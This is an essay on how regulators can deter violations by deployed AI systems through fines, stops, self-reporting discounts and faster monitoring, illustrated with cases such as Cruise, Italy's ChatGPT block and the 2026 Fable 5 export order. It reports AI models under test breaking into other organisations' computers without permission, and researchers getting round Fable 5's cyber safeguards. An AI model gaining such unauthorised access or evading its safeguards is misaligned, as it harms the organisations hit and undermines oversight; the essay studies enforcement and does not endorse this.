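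The enforcer can also estimate the total number of violations from two independent sets of reports, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. Suppose customers report 60 violations, an outside auditor finds 50, and six appear on both lists. Customers therefore reported 12% of the violations the auditor found. If they also reported 12% of all violations, their 60 reports imply a total of about 500. The two lists together contain 104 distinct violations, so the detection probability is about 0.21. If both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be too large, and the enforcer will underestimate the total and overestimate its detection probability.

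### The incentive to conceal

The operator also influences the detection probability, because it decides what the system logs, how long to keep the records and how hard its staff look for faults. Suppose it could cut the probability from 0.2 to 0.05 by deleting logs early. That would save it, on average, $30,000 per violation under the one-week stop, $22,500 under a $150,000 fine and $7,500 under a $50,000 fine. Raising a sanction to make up for low detection therefore gives the operator more reason to lower detection further.

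If hiding a violation costs $20,000, an operator will hide every accident under the stop but none under the $50,000 fine. Deliberate violations are still unprofitable under the stop, because the cost of hiding one plus the remaining risk of a stop comes to $30,000, three times the gain. But a company often has to pay for concealment only once. After it shortens its log retention, it hides all later violations at no extra cost, and at a detection probability of 0.05 the expected cost of a stop falls to $10,000, the same as the gain.

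The easiest way to conceal violations is never to look for them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes this problem in environmental law, where firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but hold back for fear that regulators will use the findings against them. An AI company that tests its deployed system for violations runs the same risk.

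An enforcer can require records and punish their absence, since a missing log is usually easier to detect than the violation it would have shown. American law already has separate penalties of this kind. Kaplow and Shavell mention hit-and-run statutes, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident, and a federal law that can send people to prison for not reporting a release of hazardous substances, apart from any penalty for the release itself.

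### A lower sanction for those who report

The other response is to make reporting cheaper than silence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who reports pays *r* for certain. One who stays silent faces an examination with probability *p* and then pays *s*. The offender reports if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

and the best scheme sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, or slightly below. This doesn't weaken deterrence, because the violation costs the same on average whether the offender reports it or not. With the $150,000 fine and a detection probability of 0.2, the charge for a reported violation is $30,000, which is exactly the harm. The economist Arun Malik published an analysis of self-reporting in 1993, which Kaplow and Shavell say he wrote independently of theirs.

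When companies report their own violations, the enforcer saves the cost of examining them, and companies that dislike risk benefit from exchanging a small chance of a large loss for a fixed charge. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company discloses a toxic spill in time for someone to contain it. But the enforcer has to process every report, even for violations it would never have discovered. If an examination costs $5,000 and the detection probability is 0.2, self-reporting saves money only if each report costs less than $1,250 to process. Self-reporting also saves little where enforcers watch everyone anyway, as traffic police do; Austin's buses, for example, would need their cameras even if Waymo reported every illegal pass.

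A hard stop after every violation, reported or not, discourages reporting. Reporting costs the operator $200,000, while silence costs $40,000 on average, so the operator would report only if detection were certain. To obtain reports, the enforcer has to shorten the stop for a reported violation to a fifth of a week, about 34 hours, or replace it with a charge of at most $40,000. Either change gives up the rule that every violation has the same consequence.

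Waiving the stop for operators that report their own violations also lets their customers keep the service. The threat of a stop can still deter violations if it remains in place for operators that conceal them. Kaplow and Shavell show that a prison sentence for offenders who keep silent can deter even though hardly anyone serves it, because offenders report themselves and pay money instead.

Operators have less reason to report a fault so dangerous that the system has to stop. They lose earnings during the stop even if the enforcer calls it a precaution. If the repair takes three days, reporting costs the operator about $86,000. With a detection probability of 0.2, the stop for an unreported violation would have to last at least 15 days to make reporting worthwhile.

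A discount based on the average probability of detection also mainly attracts violations that were more likely to be detected anyway. An operator that knows its own detection probability is 0.05 expects to lose $10,000 by keeping silent and won't pay $40,000 to confess. Evidence from one real scheme is at least consistent with this. The US Environmental Protection Agency lowers fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they discovered themselves, and it considers the scheme a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these cases with the ones the agency found by its usual methods and concluded that the typical self-audited violation was relatively minor and more likely to be about reporting. Firms may have kept quiet about their serious violations, or those that audit themselves may have few serious ones to disclose.

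Kaplow and Shavell think discounts in practice are often too small. They also argue that the discount should be large while the police have little evidence and small once they have a lot. An AI operator would then face a low penalty if it reported a violation before anyone else noticed, and a much higher one if it reported after the enforcer had asked for the logs.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, lost its permits after a dispute about what it had told regulators. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, the taxi hit her and braked to a stop. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

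Cruise met the department the next day. According to the department, the video Cruise played ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise disputed the department's account, saying it had shown the whole video.

On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, with immediate effect, until the company met the department's conditions for reinstatement. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. The grounds included the safety of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

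The fines came later, and all of them were for withholding information:

| Agency | Sum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | incomplete account of the collision |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, September 30, 2024 | $1,500,000 | crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice, November 14, 2024 | $500,000 | false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

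None of the $2,112,500 was a fine for the collision itself. The suspension was for both the collision and the concealment, but the department didn't specify in its order how much of it was for each. Operators therefore can't tell what Cruise would have lost by playing the whole video and describing the dragging on the first day. The department might have suspended the permits anyway for safety reasons. If operators expect that, the threat of suspension gives them little reason to be candid, which leaves only the separate penalties for false reports to encourage it.

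Even so, concealment was almost certain to be detected. The car had recorded the dragging, several agencies were investigating, and the full footage reached the department within ten days of the meeting. An operator that compared the expected penalties for reporting and concealing would have reported everything. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. This casts doubt on the whole calculation, because a discount for reporting only works if a company's staff know about it and have the authority to use it.

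Cruise never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco. In December 2024, more than thirteen months after the suspension, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension presumably made both problems worse, but no agency ordered the service to close permanently.

### Making non-compliant companies stay out

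Fines, stops and discounts all rely on someone detecting violations after deployment. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) instead examines when a regulator can set rules so that companies with noncompliant systems choose not to enter the market, while companies with compliant systems still do. The regulator can't see inside the systems and has only test results from a finite sample, so it will sometimes pass a noncompliant system.

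Suppose the operator in the running example has a noncompliant system that would earn it $31.2 million over three years if it passed a pass-or-fail test. If the test wrongly passes 5% of noncompliant systems, the attempt is worth $1.56 million, so the operator will apply unless entry costs more than that. A $2 million fee would deter it. The fee wouldn't deter an operator with a compliant system, which would expect about $28 million if the test passes 90% of such systems. Unlike a fine, the fee doesn't depend on detecting a violation later.

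In the paper's general scheme, the company pays an entry fee *C* and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence states how much the company may earn for each possible test result, up to a maximum *R*. The menu has to meet two conditions:

- No licence lets a non-compliant company expect to earn more than *C*.
- Every compliant company can find a licence under which it expects to earn more than *C*.

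Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test distributions is closed and convex. A system's test distribution gives the probability of each test result. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant, and closed if, roughly, it includes its own boundary.

Convexity is needed because a mixture's expected earnings are the average of what its parts would earn. If every licence loses money for each of two non-compliant systems, it also loses money for a company that switches between them at random, so no menu of licences can keep out both systems and admit the mixture. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator has to either exclude a company that meets the rule or admit one that doesn't.

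Even ordinary rules can fail this condition. Suppose a system must have an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of customers. One model has error rates of 5% and 14%, and another has 14% and 5%, so both fail. A company that sends each customer to one of them at random has an error rate of 9.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. The same can happen with any checklist that requires passing every item, even if the regulator could enforce each item separately. Singh and colleagues suggest either banning the mixtures too, which excludes some companies that meet the rule as written, or choosing a different measure, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups.

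Another test applied a licence scheme to image classifiers that had to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water, so a model could score well by using the background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, a model trained in the ordinary way did not earn back its fee, while one trained to do well on the rarer pictures earned the maximum.

A footnote adapts the scheme to penalties. The company starts with a credit of *C*, and the contract sets a penalty for each test result so that a non-compliant company expects to lose at least *C*. Either way, the proof assumes that companies know how their own systems perform, maximise expected profit and decide alone. The guarantee covers only the decision to enter. A company that is over-confident about its system may still enter and deploy it. Singh and colleagues add that shifting the burden of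 proof may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

The scheme also assumes that the test results come from the system that customers will use. If a company submits a careful version for testing and deploys a careless one, the licence rewards the company for a system that customers don't use, and the regulator must again look for violations in use.

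## Adjust for the time between a violation and its detection

Until now the enforcer in the running example has detected violations immediately or not at all. Suppose it still detects one in five, but only some time afterwards. An auditor might read the logs once a quarter, or a client might discover in spring that an AI adviser misled her the previous autumn. This delay has three effects:

- Harm continues, because nobody repairs a fault they don't know about.
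- Violations pile up before any of them has a consequence.
- The operator discounts the sanction, because a loss in two years matters less to it than the same loss tomorrow.

### Harm that continues

Suppose a fault causes one accidental violation a day, each doing $30,000 of harm to others. If the enforcer discovers the fault after a week, others have lost $210,000, and after twelve weeks, $2.52 million. If the operator doesn't know about the fault either, neither a stop nor a fine will change these figures. Faster monitoring is therefore worth up to $30,000 for each day sooner it detects the fault.

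The choice between a hard stop and graded penalties starts to matter on the day of detection, when a stop can end the violations at once. But a very late stop may prevent nothing, because the operator may have already replaced the faulty version. Customers would still lose the service for a week.

### Violations that pile up

The one-week stop costs the operator an average of $40,000 per violation if the enforcer responds to each violation before the next one. Twenty violations would then lead to four stops on average and cost the operator $800,000.

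Now suppose the enforcer checks only at the end of a window, such as a quarter. It finds each violation with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and halts the system for one week if it finds at least one. The chance that it finds none of *n* violations is 0.8^*n*, so the expected cost of the stop is

$200,000 × (1 − 0.8^*n*)

This cannot exceed $200,000, while the operator's gain grows by $10,000 with every violation. The table compares the stop with a fine of $60,000 for each violation found.

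| Violations in the window | Operator's gain | Expected cost of the stop | Expected cost of the fines | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| 7 | $70,000 | about $158,100 | $84,000 | $210,000 |
| 8 | $80,000 | about $166,400 | $96,000 | $240,000 |
| 19 | $190,000 | about $197,100 | $228,000 | $570,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | about $197,700 | $240,000 | $600,000 |
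| 40 | $400,000 | about $200,000 | $480,000 | $1,200,000 |

The operator loses money if it commits nineteen violations but profits if it commits twenty. The first violation adds $40,000 to the expected cost of the stop, the eighth adds about $8,400, and the twentieth adds less than $600. From the eighth on, each violation adds less to that cost than the $10,000 it saves. An operator that plans ahead will therefore either comply for the whole window or violate the limit as often as it can.

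Accidents make this worse. An operator that has had three accidental violations early in the window already faces a considerable risk of a stop, so it needs only nine deliberate violations to profit, instead of twenty. After seven accidents, even a single deliberate violation is profitable. The threat of a stop therefore does the least to deter operators whose systems have already done the most harm.

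The fine costs the operator an average of $12,000 for every violation, so it deters the first and the fortieth equally well, as long as the operator can pay. Unlike the $150,000 fine, it doesn't cover the harm. If an operator commits twenty violations anyway, others lose $600,000 under either design, and the enforcer collects $240,000 on average.

The stop fails here because the penalty is the same for one violation as for forty. A single $200,000 fine for the whole window would fail at the same number of violations. A one-week stop for each violation found would cost $40,000 per violation and would deter violations however many there were.

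The calculation also depends on how the enforcer finds violations. Suppose auditors have a 20% chance of examining this operator and find every violation if they do. The expected cost of the one-week stop is $40,000 however many violations there are, so the operator profits if it commits five or more. The fine still costs $12,000 per violation.

An enforcer that wants to keep the flat stop can check more often, so that fewer than twenty violations can happen between checks. If the system has one opportunity a day to break the limit, a check every two weeks is enough. If it has one an hour, the enforcer has to check at least every 19 hours. A system that handles thousands of cases an hour could reach twenty violations within minutes, so only automatic monitoring would be fast enough.

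### Sanctions that arrive late

A company compares sums at different dates by discounting the later ones. If it could earn a return *r* each year on its money, a fine *F* that it pays after *t* years is equivalent today to

*F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $30,000 fine two years from now is equivalent to about $24,800 today. The $60,000 fine costs the operator an average of $12,000 per violation when it comes immediately, but a delay of about 23 months reduces the present value of that cost to the operator's $10,000 gain, and a longer delay reduces it further. For an operator that discounts at 30%, as a young company short of cash might, the cost falls to $10,000 after about eight months.

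An enforcer can adjust for the delay by charging interest from the date of the violation. At 10% a year, a $30,000 fine becomes $36,300 after two years. Listokin (2007), in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, makes a similar proposal for prison sentences. Criminals discount the future, so a given sentence deters less the later it starts. Delays before conviction also differ widely, so two people with the same nominal sentence in effect receive different punishments. Listokin would keep the discounted sentence constant, so a person convicted after a longer delay would serve more time.

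Adding interest isn't enough to correct for a late stop, because the cost of a stop depends on what the operator is earning when it happens. If earnings in the running example grow by 50% a year, a one-week stop in two years will cost $450,000, or about $372,000 in today's money. If they halve every year, the same stop will cost about $41,000 in today's money. Delay makes a stop a stronger deterrent for a company that expects rapid growth and a much weaker one for a company in decline.

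Discounting also affects whether an enforcer should make punishment harsher or more likely. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) examines this question for prison terms. Extra time comes at the end of a term, where the offender discounts it most. Suppose an enforcer doubles a stop from three years to six, and the operator would have earned the same amount each year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the second three years cost the operator 75% as much as the first three, so the expected cost rises by 75%, while doubling the detection probability would raise it by 100%. The difference is negligible for a stop of a week or two.

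Discounting the future may help explain why the certainty of punishment seems to deter more than its severity, as Nagin's work on crime suggests. In the standard models, that pattern implies that criminals like risk. Mungan and Klick, in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, show that offenders who discount future money can respond the same way without liking risk.

All three works are about crime, and their arguments are mostly theoretical. A company with a finance department probably discounts future fines less steeply than an individual offender does. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year delay reduces the present value of a fine by 17%, while a detection probability of 0.2 reduces its expected value by 80%, so for most companies discounting is a minor correction. It may matter more for individual managers, who can expect to have changed jobs before a fine arrives.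 Delay causes a different problem for an AI system that learns from penalties, because a late penalty is harder to connect with the action that caused it.

### How long detection took in three incidents

Three incidents that came to light in 2026 give some idea of how long these delays are in practice. In each, a developer was testing AI models when they gained access to another organisation's computers without permission. Because the models were being tested rather than deployed, these were not violations of limits on deployed systems, but the companies and their victims published enough dates to separate the stages of the delay.

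| | Event | Discovery | Notification | Status of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | July 11 | by July 16, source unknown | July 21, when OpenAI named its models | under test |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | by August 12 | September 10 | under test |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | April to July | July 24 | July 27, and publicly on July 30 | under test |

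Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. A regulator that wanted to halt the system on July 16 wouldn't have known which company to call. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the whole delay at roughly ten days. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release and that it deactivated after the incident.

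The Medicare case took much longer. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team, reviewing past tests, had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare, and the agency's staff first looked at the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on the late notification. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

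The email came 83 days after the event. If the operator in the running example committed one violation a day for that long, it would gain $830,000, but a one-week stop would take back at most $200,000. A single stop would have to last more than four weeks to make the violations unprofitable, even if the enforcer were certain to find at least one of them. Fines of $60,000 per violation found would cost the operator $996,000 on average.

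At Anthropic, nearly all of the delay came before anyone looked for violations. The earliest cases dated from April, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, and two of the three organisations had not detected anything. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Because the search was so quick, a weekly review would presumably have caught the April cases within days. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations, but could not reach one of them at first.

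Discoveries also came in clusters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry it learnt of the Medicare breach while reviewing its tests after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic started its own review two days after OpenAI's announcement. This pattern is closer to the audit that either doesn't happen or finds every violation than to a separate one-in-five chance of detecting each one. Under such an audit, the flat stop fails after only a few violations.

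Both companies responded by halting some of their own work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its reviewers saw suspicious transcripts and before they had identified the incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. An operator can halt work on suspicion alone, whereas a regulator usually has to establish a violation before imposing a fine.

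OpenAI says it has since shortened its lag. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they interact with the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. At one violation a day, only about two would accumulate before detection, and a one-week stop would easily deter both. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Such a review can only find violations in tests whose records still exist, so an enforcer that expects long lags should require operators to keep logs for longer than the longest lag it expects.

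Some delay comes from the law itself. The European Union's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine those providers until August 2, 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet, head of policy at the campaign group SaferAI, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement in the Commission's AI Office. With so few staff, the office will probably take longer to find violations or have to concentrate on a few companies, as Touzet recommends.

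Daily fines are another way to make the sanction grow with the delay. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for general violations (Thubron, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*). A daily fine gives the operator a reason to end a continuing violation quickly, if the days are counted from its start rather than its discovery. But the fine is the same for a day with one violation as for a day with a hundred, so within each day it has the same defect as the flat stop.

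### Italy's block and fine for ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority used both designs on ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the service on November 30, 2022, and a data breach on March 20, 2023, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. The authority blocked the service ten days later but did not issue the fine until the end of 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists the main dates.

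| | Block | Fine of €15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | March 30, 2023 | November 2, 2024 |
| Publication | March 2023 | December 20, 2024 |
| Time from breach to decision | 10 days | over 19 months |
| Outcome | service returned on April 28, 2023 | court suspended it on March 21, 2025, and annulled it on March 18, 2026 |

The lag was longer than ten days for some of the violations. The authority also objected to OpenAI's use of personal data to train its models, which began before the launch, at least four months before the block.

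The block brought changes within a month. According to TuttoTech's *Il Tribunale di Roma ha annullato la multa* (2026), OpenAI complied in part and the service returned while the investigation continued. The block was faster than the fine partly because it was an emergency measure, so the authority could impose it before deciding what OpenAI had done wrong. Before imposing the fine, the authority had to send OpenAI its formal objections, which it did in January 2024, and then decide on each one. An authority that required the same proof before a stop would lose much of this speed.

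The €15 million fine was probably more than the Italian revenue OpenAI lost during four weeks without customers there. OpenAI argued that the fine far exceeded its revenue in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). The company may also have feared that other countries would follow Italy. At a discount rate of 10%, the 21 months between the breach and publication would have reduced the fine to the equivalent of about €12.7 million. The court's annulment reduced it to zero.

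The Italian authority lost because it took too long. Under the EU's data protection law, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where that establishment is. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains how this rule came to apply to the Italian case. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as an EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed over the case then, but the authority issued its own decision almost nine months later.

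According to ADVANT Nctm, the case would have stayed in Italy if a final decision had come before the recognition. The delay therefore reduced the fine's present value and also gave OpenAI time to change which enforcer had power over it. The fine might still have been overturned, since OpenAI had raised nine other grounds of appeal. The court didn't consider those grounds or decide whether OpenAI had violated the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, which could add years to the lag.

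This case gives operators only weak evidence that a regulator's stop will hurt them at once while its fine may never arrive, because the fine was the only one under the EU's data protection law for the launch of a generative AI service. A different appeal rule could also have changed the comparison. The Italian court suspended the fine three months after its publication, whereas under the proposed American bill, an emergency order to halt a system would stay in force while the company appeals.

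The authority might have done better to split its case. A regulator could have decided in weeks whether OpenAI had reported the March breach within the 72 hours that the law allows. It is much harder to decide whether a company may train a model on personal data from the internet, and European lawyers were still arguing about that three years later. By deciding both charges together, the authority delayed the simple one, and it lost both on the same day.

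## Set the scope, length and ending of a stop

So far the enforcer has missed violations or found them late, but has never raised a false alarm. Suppose its monitoring now raises one in one week out of twenty while the operator keeps to the limit. If each alarm halts the system for two weeks, the service runs for 20 weeks on average, then stops for two, so it is down about 9% of the time. This costs the operator about $18,000 a week on average and its customers about $9,000. If each false alarm led to a $50,000 fine instead, the operator would lose $2,500 a week on average and its customers would keep the service.

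If the first alarm closes the system for good, the operator has about a 7% chance of surviving a year (0.95^52). It can expect to earn about $4 million before closure, compared with $31.2 million over three years without false alarms. The threat of closure is also a much weaker deterrent, because the operator has less to lose.

False alarms weaken deterrence in another way, because an operator that complies can still be stopped. In a week without violations, the chance of an alarm is 5%. A violation, which the enforcer detects with probability 0.2, raises that chance to 24%, so it adds 19 percentage points instead of the 20 it would add without false alarms. The loss is small here, but if half of all weeks brought a false alarm, a violation would add only 10 points.

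### Why stops fall on operators that comply

The more effective a threat is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a rival cheats and when demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price drops below a set level. They then start a price war, in which they produce as much as they would without a cartel, and return to cooperating after a fixed number of periods. If the threat of a price war is strong enough, nobody cheats, so every price war follows weak demand. The firms know this but must still carry out the price war, because a firm that expected no response would start to cheat.

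An enforcer that can't distinguish violations from false alarms is in a similar position. If its threat deters every deliberate violation, its stops fall only on accidents and on operators that did nothing wrong. It can't give up stops without losing the deterrence, but it can keep them short. Let *g* be the operator's gain from a violation, *e* its weekly earnings and *d* the amount by which a violation raises the chance of an alarm. The stop then has to last at least

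*g* / (*d* × *e*)

weeks. With *d* at 0.19, about two days are enough to outweigh a gain of $10,000, and just over a week outweighs the $40,000 gain from a grave violation. Two-day stops would keep a compliant operator's service down about 1.4% of the time. Two-week stops keep it down more than six times as long, and neither violation in the example calls for them. An enforcer that is unsure of the gain, or that expects violations to pile up before it checks, would add a margin.

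Another way to spare compliant operators is to demand better evidence and punish more heavily. The economist David Pearce argued in 1992 (quoted by the blogger yyasuda, 2010) that punishing more readily but less severely is generally less efficient, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well. Suppose the enforcer acts only when two independent monitors raise an alarm, instead of one. False alarms fall from one week in 20 to one in 400, and the detection probability falls from 0.2 to 0.04. A five-week stop then deters about as well as a one-week stop did before, but it keeps a compliant operator shut down 1.2% of the time instead of 4.8%. The advantage shrinks if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, and a small operator may not survive a five-week stop.

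### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. the next day, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

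The government had published no limit on how easily users could bypass a model's safeguards, so Anthropic had none to comply with. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a known threat works as a deterrent. It is more useful for deciding how broad a stop should be and how it should end.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The stop still depended on penalties for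 enforcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that non-compliance would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Several lawyers doubt that the department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule covers only specified countries, whereas the order barred nationals of every foreign country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible but thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the company denied.

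Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it suspended both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too, and Rozenshtein notes that this could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

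Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government, saying it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. As a plaintiff, Legion had a reason to describe its losses in strong terms. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but switching took work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that relied on the suspended models, and to check whether customer contracts and validation procedures allowed a substitute. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects cautious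 buyers to split their work between suppliers, which also costs money.

### Two accounts of the evidence

Both sides agree that Amazon found a bypass. They disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded.

According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

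Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested several other models, including weaker ones, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, though the company had a great deal to gain from this result. The government's evidence is harder to assess, because the department gave it to Anthropic only verbally at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the bureau had not needed an interagency review.

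Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate worry, that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. If that worry was part of the reason for the export limits, better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have been enough to address it. Without a published limit, it isn't clear what would have counted as a false alarm.

### How the order ended

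The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. On June 18, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for his criteria for restoring access, his timetable and the name of whoever would decide. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

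The models returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could vet a short list of users but not the general public.

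On June 30 Lutnick announced that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by both models and withdrawn the controls, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also increases the number of harmless programming requests that are blocked.

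Anthropic also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The final terms went well beyond the original flaw. An open-ended stop gives the enforcer bargaining power because every further day costs the operator money. The government may have obtained useful commitments this way, but other companies can't tell from the settlement what would lead to a stop or end one.

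### Whether the enforcer will go through with it

A stop deters operators only if they expect the enforcer to use it. Once a violation has happened, the enforcer may be tempted not to, because a stop can't undo the violation and may hurt many customers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The members of Green and Porter's cartel face the same temptation, since they would all gain from skipping a price war when they know nobody has cheated.

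A year-long stop would cost the operator in the running example $10.4 million. If the detection probability is 0.2 and the operator believes that the enforcer would impose the stop after only 1% of detections, the expected cost of a violation is $20,800. A one-week stop that always follows detection has an expected cost of $40,000. The one-week stop is therefore the stronger deterrent unless the operator believes that the enforcer would impose the year-long stop after at least 2% of detections.

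Large operators have the most reason to doubt the threat of a stop. Hospitals and government agencies that depend on a system will object to halting it, so an operator can gain some protection by becoming hard to replace. An enforcer can make the threat more believable by keeping the stop short and narrow and ensuring that customers have a substitute. It can also make the stop automatic, so that no official has to decide to impose it, but then every false alarm will halt the system.

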